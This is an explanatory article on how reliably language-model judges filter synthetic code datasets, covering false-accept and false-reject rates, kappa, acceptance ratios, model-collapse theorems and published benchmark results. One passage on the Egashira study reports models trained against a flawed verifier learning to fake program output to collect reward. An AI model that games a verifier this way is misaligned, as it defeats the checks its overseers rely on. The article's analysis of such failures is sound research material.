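# How reliably language models filter generated code for correctness, and what chain-of-thought prompting does to their errors

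## What a correctness filter does and how its mistakes are counted

Companies that train language models to program need large numbers of examples, each pairing a plain-language instruction with code that carries it out. Paying expert programmers to write millions of these would cost too much, so a language model usually writes both the instruction and the code. NVIDIA's *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) released 5 million such pairs, and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. These models make mistakes, and wrong solutions could harm the model trained on them, so builders filter the examples before adding them to the dataset.

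The survey *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs* (Chen, Arthur and colleagues, 2024) sorts filters by mechanism: hand-written rules that drop things like overlong lines, interpreters that execute the code, small trained models that score it, and large language models that read it. A judge filter belongs to the last kind. It shows a language model one instruction and its solution, asks for a Yes or a No, and keeps the pair only if the answer is Yes.

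### Why a model reads the code when a computer could run it

Where possible, running code is a better test of correctness than reading it, because running it shows directly what a reader has to infer. *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?* (2024) includes a small comparison of the two. The researchers generated ten candidate solutions for each problem in HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, and picked the best candidate either by running model-written tests or by asking a model whether the code was correct. Picking by tests raised the share of problems solved by about 14%, more than asking the model did. This supports running code where possible, but it doesn't show how inaccurate a model is when it judges a single solution by reading, because choosing among ten candidates is easier than accepting or rejecting one.

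Not all generated code can be run, though. In *Genetic Instruct*, Majumdar, Noroozi and colleagues (2024) call execution the ideal check but note that it can be hindered by constraints of the programming language, missing dependencies, and solutions that belong inside a larger codebase which may not be available in full. For self-contained synthetic problems, Meta's team ran a parser, a code checker and unit tests. But many other training answers mixed prose with code, and some users had asked only for pseudo-code or for an edit to a few lines of a program, so the team used earlier versions of Llama 3 to judge those answers.

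Filtering by execution also requires tests, because a program that runs without crashing may still do the wrong thing. *ExecVerify* (2026) ran synthetic programs on generated inputs and removed cases that crashed, timed out or produced overlong outputs, which reduced the dataset from 239,992 instances to 201,537. This filter suits the paper's purpose of teaching models to predict what code does when it runs, but it would not show whether a program meets an instruction.

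If no tests exist, a model can write them, but they may be wrong. Ahmad and colleagues had one model write the solutions and ten assertions for each, and the pass rates clustered at 0% and 100%. They attributed the complete failures to incorrect tests or to solutions that could not practically run, and the complete passes partly to the model's tests agreeing with its own solutions. Even in their test-writing prompt, two of the five sample assertions wrongly expect the text "None" from a function that returns Python's empty value None, so correct code would fail both.

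### How Genetic-Instruct builds its dataset

NVIDIA's Genetic-Instruct pipeline is a useful example because its developers published the whole judge prompt. They first described the pipeline in July 2024 and published a revised paper in the industry track of ACL 2025, a large computational linguistics conference. The pipeline uses large language models (LLMs) for three jobs and runs as follows.

1. The Instructor-LLM writes new instructions. In the revised version it starts from 512 interview-style coding questions and applies one of two operations, each with probability one half. "Mutation" rewrites a single instruction, for instance by adding a constraint. "Crossover" shows the model a few instructions as examples and requests up to 20 new ones.
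2. The Coder-LLM writes a Python solution for each instruction.
3. A syntax check, using Python's own parser, discards code that does not parse. The program itself never runs.
4. The Judge-LLM reads the instruction and the solution and returns Yes or No.
5. Pairs with a Yes join the pool, and their instructions can serve as parents for later ones. Twenty such pools grow in parallel until they reach their target size. Another model then removes questions that paraphrase benchmark problems.

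The published dataset holds more than 7.5 million pairs. When the judge answers Yes, the solution enters the training data and the instruction can be used to generate new ones. A badly posed instruction that the judge accepts can therefore lead to more instructions derived from it, even if nobody reuses its code.

One of the mutations adds a deliberately wrong "reference solution" to the instruction as misdirection, so the judge's input will sometimes contain this broken program alongside the one it should assess. Ahmad and colleagues, who built OpenCodeInstruct with the same method, later dropped instructions that contained Python snippets because they found them noisy.

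One setting that matters for the judge's reliability is that Majumdar and colleagues used the same model in all three roles. In their main experiments this was Mixtral 8x7B in the first version and the larger Mixtral 8x22B in the revised one, both from the French company Mistral. If the model misreads an instruction when it writes the code, it may well misread it the same way when it judges the code. Ahmad and colleagues saw something similar. When one Qwen model both wrote and rated their solutions, the ratings came out high, which they attribute to a "self-consistency bias".

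The second setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Near zero, the model picks the most likely next word every time. At 1.0, the value for this judge, it draws words in proportion to their predicted probability (here with the least likely ones excluded). The same pair can then get a Yes on one run and a No on the next, and in the first version's pseudo-code the judge reads each pair only once.

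### What the judge prompt asks for

The prompt tells the model that it is an expert Python programmer and that it should look at the core logic of the function, leaving aside examples and print statements. The solution has to meet four criteria:

1. The marked section contains a code solution, in any programming language.
2. The code would execute without error, given the proper libraries and correct inputs.
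3. The code "seems to answer the problem if it was to be used correctly".
4. The solution is elegant and does not seem overly complicated.

The judge has to describe its reasoning in fewer than 30 words and then put Yes or No in a box on the last line. The prompt also contains few-shot examples, which are solved cases that show the judge what to do. (The instructions label the last line "Decision" and the examples label it "Score", a slip that probably matters little.)

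Only the third criterion concerns whether the code does what the instruction says, and it is weak. A sorting function that works on ordinary lists but crashes on an empty one would still seem to answer the problem. The criteria don't mention unusual inputs, and 30 words leave little room to trace a loop step by step. A judge could follow this prompt faithfully and still pass a fair amount of wrong code.

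Under the fourth criterion, the judge should answer No to correct but clumsy code, so a No does not always mean that the code is wrong. Anyone who scores the judge against test results will count some of those rejections as errors, even though the judge followed the prompt.

Other judge filters also test for more than correctness. Meta's gave one point for correctness and one for style, and the team kept only answers that earned both. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which describes synthetic data for AI agents, the table of rejection reasons has 1,840 entries, 895 of them for an incorrect or incomplete result. The rest cover forbidden file access, unnatural behaviour, and cases where the agent did not actually use the skill it was supposed to.

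Neither version of the Genetic-Instruct paper measures the judge's error rates. Majumdar and colleagues ran the pipeline without mutation and without crossover, and they varied the dataset size, the seed questions and the generating model, but they never ran it without the judge. The closest experiment is the change of generating model. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 66.9% on four coding benchmarks when trained on data from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 56.5% with data from Mixtral 8x7B. But each swap replaced the instruction writer, the coder and the judge together, so the results don't show how much of the ten-point difference came from better judging. The first version says that an effective judge "can better discern the quality of samples", which is plausible, but neither version tests it.

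So the dataset has more than 7.5 million pairs that a judge approved, with no estimate of how many are wrong or how many correct solutions the judge rejected. We have to piece together other researchers' measurements to estimate those two numbers for judges of this kind and to see how asking for reasoning changes them.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

A judge is scored by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, the verdicts treated as true. These labels usually come from running a test suite, and they can be wrong too. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) checked the 460 problems in the CoderEval benchmark before using it. They removed 59 problems because the benchmark's own solution failed the tests, and 27 others because a function that did nothing, or only returned a fixed dummy value, passed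 them.

Each verdict falls into one of four cells when compared with the reference label. The counts below are an invented example with 1,000 solutions, of which 900 are correct.

| Reference label | Judge answers Yes (pair kept) | Judge answers No (pair dropped) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code (900) | Correct accept: 810 | False reject: 90 |
| Wrong code (100) | False accept: 20 | Correct reject: 80 |

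The false-accept rate is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-reject rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. The denominator of each rate is the total for one row of the table, not all 1,000 solutions.

Three quantities describe the dataset. The base rate is the share of solutions that are correct before filtering (90%). The yield is the share of all solutions that the filter keeps (830 out of 1,000, or 83%). The purity is the share of kept solutions that are correct (810 out of 830, or 97.6%). The false-accept rate, 20% in this example, is easy to confuse with the share of wrong code in the finished dataset, which is 2.4%. They differ because the share of wrong code also depends on the base rate and the false-reject rate.

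Most papers call the two errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but they do not agree on which is which. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), a false positive is buggy code that the model accepts. *ReCatcher* (2025), which compares versions of code-writing models, calls the same error a false negative. Both usages make sense, because a "positive" can be either a program that passes or a bug that the judge finds.

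The choice of what to call a positive can reverse the meaning of a result. The pipeline in *SynthTools* (2025) uses a judge to check the responses of simulated software tools. The judge was right in 680 of 698 cases, with a false-positive rate of 0%. If a positive is a response that the judge accepts, all 18 mistakes were good responses that it rejected, which only reduced the amount of data. If a positive is a fault that the judge reports, all 18 were bad responses that it accepted. The terms "false accept" and "false reject" avoid this ambiguity.

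### Why accuracy misleads, and what kappa corrects

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference label. For the judge in the table, it is 890 out of 1,000, or 89%. A judge that answers Yes to everything would be right about the 900 correct solutions and wrong about the other 100, so its accuracy would be 90%. By this measure, the judge that removed 80 of the 100 wrong programs scores slightly lower than one that removed none.

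The distortion grows as the base rate moves away from one half, and benchmarks are often designed to have a base rate of one half. Jin and Chen paired every task with one correct and one buggy program. On a set like theirs, the judge from the table would score 85% and a judge that always says Yes would score 50%. Accuracy on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a dataset in which most solutions are correct. The two error rates carry over better, provided that the wrong programs in the benchmark are about as hard to spot as those in the dataset. This condition may not hold, since a planted bug may look quite different from one a model made itself.

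Cohen's kappa is a common attempt to repair accuracy by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance. Write p_o for the observed share of cases in which the judge and the reference label agree. Write p_e for the share in which they would agree if the judge handed out the same number of Yeses at random. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, the observed agreement p_o is 0.89. The judge outputs Yes for 83% of solutions and 90% are correct, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.83 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.10 = 0.764, and kappa is 0.53. For the judge that always outputs Yes, p_o and p_e are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.

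Crupi and colleagues treat values below 0.10 as equivalent to chance, 0.10 to 0.20 as weak, 0.21 to 0.40 as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, and anything higher as substantial or better. The best judge in their study, GPT-4-turbo, reached 0.21 on Java and 0.10 on Python with the prompt they selected. GPT-4-turbo is now several generations old, so these values illustrate the scale but don't show how well current models perform.

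Kappa has two weaknesses as a measure for choosing a filter. First, it still depends on the base rate. With the same error rates, the judge from the table gets a kappa of 0.53 when 90% of solutions are correct and 0.70 when half are. Second, it combines both kinds of error into one number, so a lenient judge and a strict one can get the same score. The difference usually matters to someone building a dataset, because a lenient judge leaves bugs in the data and a strict one throws away good examples.

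Agreement between two models is even weaker evidence. *From Procedures to Permissions* validates its judge, GLM-5.2, by comparing its decisions with those of GPT-6 Sol on 100 samples, of which 91% matched. This is a reasonable test of how much the choice of judge matters, which is how the paper presents it. The paper also takes the result as support for using the judge as a practical filter, but the support for that is weaker because two models can agree by accepting the same wrong work. The 91% figure gives neither a false-accept rate nor a false-reject rate.

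### Four ways to get a verdict out of a model

An error rate applies to a judge and its prompt together, and papers are often unclear about what the prompt made the model do. The most important detail is whether the model gives its reasoning before or after its verdict.

A direct verdict has no written reasoning. Jin and Chen use a direct-verdict prompt as their baseline, in which the model reads the requirement and the code and answers only "Yes" or "No".

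In a verdict-first explanation, the model answers and then gives its reasons. Jin and Chen use two such prompts. One requests a verdict and a short rationale, and the other requests a verdict, then an explanation if the answer was No, then a repaired program. The judge prompt in OpenCodeInstruct is also verdict-first, since its answer format puts each score from 1 to 5 before the justification. A language model generates each word based only on the text before it, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot change it. However, the request for an explanation can affect the verdict because it is in the prompt from the start, and a model told it must list faults may answer differently from one that is not.

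Chain-of-thought prompting reverses the order by asking the model to write out its reasoning step by step before giving a verdict. Crupi and colleagues did this in two calls. The first ended with the cue to think step by step, and the second fed the resulting text back to the model and asked for a final Yes or No. WaveCoder, another dataset project in the survey by Chen and colleagues, had GPT-4 go through each example step by step before classing it as valid or invalid. The Genetic-Instruct judge also reasons first, and its developers call this chain of thought, but its reasoning is limited to 30 words, so results for judges that write several paragraphs may not apply to it.

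Jin and Chen, for example, mix up the terms. They call their more elaborate prompts "explanation- and CoT-style prompting" (CoT stands for chain of thought) and cite in support earlier work in which the model analysed the code before deciding, but their own prompts put the decision first. Their results are therefore good evidence about explanations that follow a verdict, but much weaker evidence about chain of thought.

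A reasoning model, which some papers call a thinking model, is trained to produce long reasoning before it answers. An early example is QwQ-32B-Preview, which Ahmad and colleagues tried for generating solutions. Such a model will normally reason at length even if the prompt requests a bare Yes or No, unless the user switches the reasoning off, which some models allow. The same one-line prompt can thus produce a direct verdict from one model and pages of analysis from another, so readers need to know whether the model reasoned as well as what the prompt said.

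## How error rates determine what stays in the dataset

Given the base rate and a judge's two error rates, we can calculate how much data its filter will keep and how much of that data will be correct. Call the base rate p, the false-accept rate a and the false-reject rate r. The filter keeps a fraction 1 − r of the correct solutions and a fraction a of the wrong ones, so

yield = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

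purity = p(1 − r) / yield.

For the judge in the previous section (p = 0.9, a = 0.2, r = 0.1), the formulas give 0.83 for the fraction kept and 0.976 for purity, which match the counts in its table. The purity formula also applies outside code. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) contains the same expression for a classifier meant to keep real data and drop synthetic data.

### The acceptance ratio

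The effect of a filter is easier to see in odds. The odds of correctness are the number of correct solutions for each wrong one, p / (1 − p). Filtering multiplies the number of correct solutions by 1 − r and the number of wrong ones by a, so

odds after = odds before × (1 − r) / a.

The factor (1 − r) / a is the acceptance ratio. For the same judge it is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so the odds rise from 9 to 40.5.

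A judge that accepts 60% of the correct code and 60% of the wrong code has a ratio of 1, so it discards 40% of the data without changing the proportion that is correct. A ratio below 1 lowers that proportion. This could happen if a judge rejected long programs as inelegant, and the long programs were the ones that handled unusual inputs. If such a judge accepted 50% of the correct code and 60% of the wrong code, a dataset that started out 70% correct would end up 66% correct.

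A builder can also use the formula to decide which error to fix first. The ratio can't exceed 1/a, because 1 − r can't exceed 1. A judge with a false-accept rate of 20% and a false-reject rate of 10% has a ratio of 4.5. Removing all its false rejects would raise the ratio only to 5, while halving its false-accept rate would raise it to 9.

The purity of the filtered dataset depends heavily on how much of the code was correct before filtering, even with the same judge. With a ratio of 4.5, a base rate of 90% gives a purity of 97.6%, a base rate of 50% gives 81.8%, and a base rate of 20% gives 52.9%. A filter that works well on easy exercises may therefore leave a dataset that is nearly half wrong on problems that the generator usually fails.

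### A strict filter and a lenient one

Suppose a builder has 10,000 pairs, of which 7,000 are correct, and can choose between two judges.

| | Filter A (strict) | Filter B (lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate | 10% | 50% |
| False-reject rate | 40% | 10% |
| Acceptance ratio | 6 | 1.8 |
| Correct pairs kept | 4,200 | 6,300 |
| Wrong pairs kept | 300 | 1,500 |
| Total kept | 4,500 | 7,800 |
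| Purity | 93.3% | 80.8% |

Filter A leaves a fifth as many wrong pairs in the dataset as Filter B, but it also discards 2,800 correct ones. Filter B is more accurate, judging 78% of the pairs correctly compared with 69% for Filter A.

The choice depends partly on how much computing time it takes to generate new pairs. If it takes little, the builder can run Filter A on about 17,300 pairs and keep 7,800, the same number that Filter B keeps. About 520 of them would be wrong, compared with 1,500 under Filter B. A false reject would then only add some computing time, while a false accept would leave a bug in the training data. But this reasoning depends on the correct pairs that Filter A rejects being similar to the ones it keeps, and they may not be.

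### When hard problems have higher error rates

A judge is likely to make more mistakes on harder problems, and the generator will too. To model this, we can split the same 10,000 pairs into two equal groups and give the judge different error rates on each.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct before filtering | 90% | 50% | 70% |
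| False-accept rate | 10% | 30% | 26.7% |
| False-reject rate | 20% | 60% | 34.3% |
| Correct pairs kept | 3,600 | 1,000 | 4,600 |
| Wrong pairs kept | 50 | 750 | 800 |
| Purity | 98.6% | 57.1% | 85.2% |

Filtering reduces hard pairs from 50% of the data to 32.4%, and only 57.1% of the hard pairs that remain are correct. This is well below the overall purity of 85.2% because 750 of the 800 remaining incorrect pairs are in the hard group. Generating more data and filtering it the same way would not help, since the new data would have the same imbalance.

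The overall error rates are also specific to this mix of problems. A builder who measured them on this mix and then applied the judge only to hard problems would expect 71% purity but get 57%.

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports that strict reliance on model-written unit tests can similarly tilt the training data towards simpler problems. In a sample of its Python data, 49% of the solutions that failed those tests passed tests written by junior programmers. That figure is a share of the rejected solutions, whereas a false-reject rate is a share of the correct ones. Filter A has a false-reject rate of 40%, and 51% of what it rejects is correct. The judge from the previous section has a false-reject rate of only 10%, yet 53% of what it rejects is correct, because so much of the code it was given was correct.

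### Shared blind spots

Difficulty is one reason why a judge's errors may coincide with the generator's. Another is that both may misunderstand the same thing. For each instruction, let g be the chance that the generator gets it wrong, and j the chance that the judge would accept the wrong solution. The share of all pairs that are both wrong and kept is the average of g × j, and

average of (g × j) = (average g) × (average j) + covariance of g and j.

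The covariance is positive when the judge tends to miss errors on the same instructions where the generator tends to make them. More wrong code then survives the filter than you would expect from the two averages.

Errors shared by the generator and the judge also change which mistakes stay in the dataset. Suppose that 2,400 of 3,000 wrong solutions contain unrelated slips, and the judge accepts 5% of them. The other 600 all come from one misreading, such as taking "subsequence" to mean "substring", and the judge accepts 90% of those because it interprets the word the same way. The filter keeps 120 slips and 540 misreadings. Its false-accept rate of 22% looks moderate, but the misreading's share of the wrong code rises from 20% to 82%. A model trained on this data would encounter the same mistake hundreds of times, with little to contradict it.

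A verifier may have a high false-accept rate because it shares the generator's blind spots or because it is lenient with every model's errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates the two explanations by testing every combination of generator and verifier on questions about medical images, without telling the verifier which model wrote the answer. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, every verifier was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models'. This design isolates the effect well, but its size could be quite different for code.

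There is direct evidence that programs written by models share faults. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisits the old software engineering idea of having several teams write the same program so that their independent mistakes can be outvoted. It found 429 coinciding failures among 48 programs written by AI agents, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. A judge filter may make the same errors because it is given the same ambiguous instruction as the generator.

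Checks that a model writes for its own code can fail in this way too. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts by AI agents to write engineering simulations. In 71 of them (28.5%), the code and the agent's own reference calculations shared an error or an unverified assumption. In one case, the Kimi K3 model misinterpreted a material parameter in the program and then used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected test results.

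The single-model pipeline of Majumdar and colleagues is especially exposed to this problem. Switching to another judge would probably help, but perhaps less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their architectures differed.

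The same correlation weakens a filter that requires several judges to agree. Two judges that each accept 20% of wrong code will both accept only 4% of it if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss exactly the same programs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies had errors about as correlated as judges from the same company. This differs somewhat from the result of Kim and colleagues, but one study used judgements of which answer is better and the other used exam questions.

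### What passes from one generation to the next

Genetic-Instruct can use accepted instructions to seed new ones, but Majumdar and colleagues state that it does not use the seed data's code solutions when it creates instructions. A wrong solution therefore stays in the dataset as a single bad example, while a malformed instruction can be used to generate more instructions.

The prompts make this kind of inheritance quite likely. Four of the five mutation prompts have the model write out the original instruction before or after changing it, so the model may copy a contradiction word for word. In crossover, a malformed instruction can be one of three examples for a batch that typically yields about ten new instructions. One mutation deliberately adds wrong code to the instruction, so that code can spread too.

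How far malformed instructions spread depends on the judge. Suppose that 5% of instructions derived from sound ones are malformed, as are 80% of those derived from malformed ones, and that each generation descends only from the one before. If the judge accepts both kinds equally often, the malformed share rises from 5% in the first generation to about 16% in the sixth. If it accepts 90% of the pairs with sound instructions but only 50% of those with malformed ones, the share rises from 2.8% to about 5% over the same generations. The share of wrong solutions to sound instructions would not build up, because the generator writes each solution from scratch.

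False rejects also compound over rounds, because a rejected pair's instruction can't become a parent even if the instruction was fine. In the difficulty example, the filter kept 35% of the hard pairs and 73% of the easy ones. If new instructions were as hard as their parents, the hard share would fall from 50% to 32%, then 19%, then 10% over three rounds. The mutation prompt partly counteracts this, since it calls for a harder problem each time.

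Wrong solutions can still lead indirectly to more wrong solutions in later datasets. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on their data could generate the next dataset. Any habits it learned from wrong solutions would then affect the new code. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) argues that if the judge comes from the same model family as the generator, its preferences narrow along with the generator's style, and it accepts worse code with growing confidence.

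### The main theorem on imperfect verification

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a verifier must be for training on filtered synthetic data to succeed. The title refers to the decline in performance that can follow when models train on the output of other models. The theorem rests on a simplified setting:

- Each example is an input, represented as a point in a space with many dimensions, with one of two equally common labels. The inputs are genuine, but a model supplies the labels, and some are wrong.
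- Any two inputs with the same true label are about equally similar to each other.
- The verifier keeps each correctly labelled example with probability 1 − r and each wrongly labelled one with probability a. It decides on each example independently.
- A linear classifier trains on the examples that remain, and their number grows without limit.

Under these conditions there is a breakdown point, which in the notation used here is

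p* = 1 / (1 + a / (1 − r)).

The trained classifier matches the best possible classifier on 100% of new inputs if the share of wrong labels before filtering, 1 − p, is below p*, and on 0% if that share is above p*, because it has then learned the labels the wrong way round.

The condition 1 − p < p* rearranges to p(1 − r) > (1 − p)a. The left side is the share of pairs that are correct and kept, and the right side is the share that are wrong and kept, so the theorem's condition is that purity exceeds 50%. With two labels and interchangeable inputs, correct and wrong examples push the classifier in opposite directions, and with enough data it follows the majority.

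A dataset builder should expect worse performance than this result implies. Filters A and B have breakdown points of 86% and 64%, so with only 30% of the solutions wrong, both would lead to a perfect classifier. Using no filter would too, since its breakdown point is 50%. The difference between the filters matters when data is limited, and simulations by Feng and colleagues support this. Better verifiers generally gave better classifiers, and with one weak verifier, training on about 10,000 examples worked better than training on more.

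They also tested the idea on a model that predicts the eigenvalues of small matrices. The generator's answers were within 1% of the truth only 20.2% of the time. They filtered its output with verifiers that kept every correct answer and a chosen fraction of the wrong ones. Without filtering, a model trained on 10 million examples did worse than the generator, while perfect filtering nearly doubled the accuracy. The trained model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65. Since about 80% of the answers were wrong, the theorem predicts a threshold nearer 0.80. One likely reason for the difference is that a wrong eigenvalue may still be close enough to the right one to teach the model something useful.

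A third experiment suggests that a stronger model isn't always a better selector. Llama 2 wrote news summaries, and either Llama 2 itself or a stronger Llama 3 model selected which to keep. Training on Llama 2's selections produced a better model than training on Llama 3's, which worked about as well as random selection. But both models selected the text to which they assigned the highest probability, without judging its quality, so the result doesn't directly apply to a judge that answers Yes or No.

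### Later theorems, and errors that don't average out

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that treating synthetic data as correct data with random label errors ignores how generators actually make mistakes. They study linear regression, where a model estimates a list of numbers, θ*, from noisy data. Their verifier has its own estimate of those numbers, θ_c, and accepts examples that are close enough to what θ_c predicts. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias.

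Their first theorem covers one round of generating, filtering and retraining. Filtering removes some random error from the estimate but pulls it towards the verifier's belief, so the estimate improves only if the first effect outweighs the second. Their second theorem covers repeated rounds. If θ_k is the estimate after k rounds, then for some constant ρ below 1,

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + a sampling-error term,

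where E denotes an average over random data. The sampling error vanishes as the number of accepted examples per round grows. The estimate therefore converges to θ_c, which is what the verifier believes, and reaches the truth only if the verifier is unbiased. A stricter verifier gets there faster but doesn't change the destination. For code, this suggests that repeated training through the same judge could improve a model at first and later teach it the judge's misconceptions.

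Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can be too strict. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) gave a verifier access to the truth and varied its error threshold. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, tightening the threshold first reduced the prediction error and then increased it, because too few examples remained. In some conditions, the verifier also left less to learn because it mostly selected examples that the original model already handled well, much as a code filter can keep mostly easy problems.

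*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It found that training improves the model if J = (1 − r) − a is positive and makes it worse if J is negative. J is zero exactly when the acceptance ratio is 1. Experiments on Python tasks matched this prediction, and when J was positive, the verifier's errors mainly slowed learning. A positive J is a weaker requirement than a purity above 50% because the verifier judges the model again as it improves, so even a small advantage for correct code can accumulate.

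But that result assumes random errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call errors systematic if they depend on the question and the answer. They trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a certain word. Progress stopped early when the word was "Certainly", but when it was "python", the models learned to write what looked like a program and its output, with an arbitrary number as the result, and performance collapsed. Systematic false rejects only delayed training. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. A review of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), similarly concludes that the harm depends less on the error rate than on whether the model can find and repeat the error.

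Real systematic errors may do less damage than these planted ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on Python exercises with either the usual few tests per task or about a hundred. The small test suites accepted the same wrong programs every time. In the main experiment, about 48% of the 2,821 suspect solutions that earned a reward were definitely wrong. Yet after 400 training steps, the two groups' scores on new problems differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The models had made these mistakes from the start and did not learn to make them more often.

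When a judge filters a dataset only once, the generator can't learn to exploit the judge's errors, so the collapse that Egashira and colleagues saw is less of a concern. It becomes more of a concern if the trained model writes the next dataset and the same judge filters it.

### Which assumptions a code judge breaks

The assumption that all inputs with the same label are equally similar is the least realistic one for code. Programming problems come in families, and a model can learn one family well and another badly. Purity above 50% across the dataset is therefore not enough, and purity probably needs to exceed 50% within each family. Suppose that 700 instructions are open to the misreading of "subsequence" described earlier. The generator misreads 600 and gets 100 right, and the judge accepts 540 of the wrong solutions and 80 of the correct ones. If the judge also accepts 80% of the other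 correct solutions, the dataset as a whole is 89% correct. But 87% of the accepted solutions to these 700 instructions are wrong, and a model trained on them would probably learn the misreading.

The theorem also allows only two labels, so an example can be wrong in only one way, while a programming problem has countless wrong solutions. Bugs that differ from program to program don't reinforce one another, and a program with one bug still contains plenty of correct code, so a model might learn to solve a problem even if most of the examples were slightly wrong. Mistakes that many programs share are much more like the theorem's wrong labels, so the kind of error left after filtering can matter as much as the number of errors.

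Finally, the theorem assumes genuine inputs and independent selection. But in Genetic-Instruct a model writes the instructions, and the judge's verdict on one pair affects which instructions exist later. If an instruction contradicts itself, no solution to it is correct, so a better model for writing solutions would not help, and the pair stays out of the dataset only if the judge rejects it.

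## How judges score against executed tests

These formulas require the judge's two error rates. Studies that compare verdicts with test results can supply them, although some report only accuracy or another combined score.

### Eight models judging CoderEval

Crupi and colleagues published both rates for eight models in 2025. Three sizes of DeepSeek Coder, three sizes of CodeLlama, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo wrote solutions to problems from CoderEval, a benchmark of Java and Python functions taken from open-source projects. The models then judged these solutions and the human-written reference solutions, a total of 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. Each judge received the problem description, the function's signature and the code, but no tests or reference solution to compare against, so it had about as much information as a judge filter.

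Newer models have since replaced all eight. With a chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4-turbo, the best of them, scored as follows.

| GPT-4-turbo | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Correct functions accepted | 72% | 46% |
| False-reject rate | 28% | 54% |
| False-accept rate | 50% | 35% |
| Acceptance ratio | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The judge was lenient in Java and strict in Python, but it was a weak filter in both. If 70% of the pairs in a dataset were correct, filtering with the Java rates would raise that share to only 77% and discard about a third of the pairs. Filtering with the Python rates would raise it to 75% and discard 57%.

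Smaller models did worse. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B accepted 82% of the correct Java functions and 79% of the wrong ones, so a filter built on it would remove about a fifth of the data almost at random. Overall results changed little across four prompts. They also held for the 80 Java and 58 Python problems that need no code beyond the function itself and the standard library. This matters for synthetic datasets because most of their exercises are self-contained.

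### Human-written code

Crupi and colleagues also found that every judge accepted a smaller share of human-written functions than passed the tests. With GPT-4-turbo judging Java, the accepted share minus the passing share was −0.47 for human-written code and between +0.19 and +0.41 for code from each of the eight models.

Part of this contrast comes from the design of the study. The researchers removed every problem whose reference solution failed its tests, so all the remaining human-written functions were correct and a judge could only underrate them. Most of the model-written functions were wrong, so a judge had many more chances to overrate them.

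Comparing false-reject rates is fairer. The −0.47 figure means GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written functions, all of which had passed the tests. For correct Java code written by models, combining the published numbers gives a false-reject rate of roughly 20%. The gap is still large, and Crupi and colleagues suggest this is because human code looks less natural to a language model. Another possible reason is that the human solutions cover every problem, while the correct model-written ones come mostly from problems that models can solve.

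The lower rate applies to a synthetic dataset, because all of its code is model-written. Using that rate raises GPT-4-turbo's acceptance ratio in Java from 1.4 to about 1.6. Someone who uses a judge to clean code from public repositories should expect to lose more good examples.

The study found little evidence that judges favour their own code. GPT-4-turbo overrated its own functions more than other models' functions, but the effect size was negligible, and the other judges showed no such preference.

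### CodeJudge-Eval and the most frequent answer

In an earlier benchmark, CodeJudge-Eval, models had to predict whether and how a program would fail. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write Python solutions to problems from coding websites, then ran each solution on every test separately. A program could pass, contain a syntax error, give a wrong output, crash, or run for more than two seconds. In the easy version of the benchmark, the judge chose whether the program passed every test, had a syntax error, or failed in some other way. The middle and hard versions split that last answer by type of failure, giving six and nine options.

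The final set had 1,860 solutions, of which 178 were correct. In the easy version, "fails in some other way" was the right answer 81.2% of the time, so a judge could score 81.2% by always choosing it. The table compares this strategy with the three strongest models, which answered with a single letter and were given no solved examples.

| Accuracy | Easy (3 options) | Middle (6 options) | Hard (9 options) |
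|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent answer | 81.2% | 31.3% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 31.6% | 30.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1% | 31.2% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.4% | 31.3% | 28.4% |

GPT-4o beat the constant answer by three points on the easy version, and the other two models fell just short of it. On the middle version, no model beat it by even half a point. But the models were not just guessing, because they did better on macro F1, which Zhao and colleagues calculated to weight all categories equally, however rare. On the easy version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a macro F1 of 50.8, and the constant answer had 29.9.

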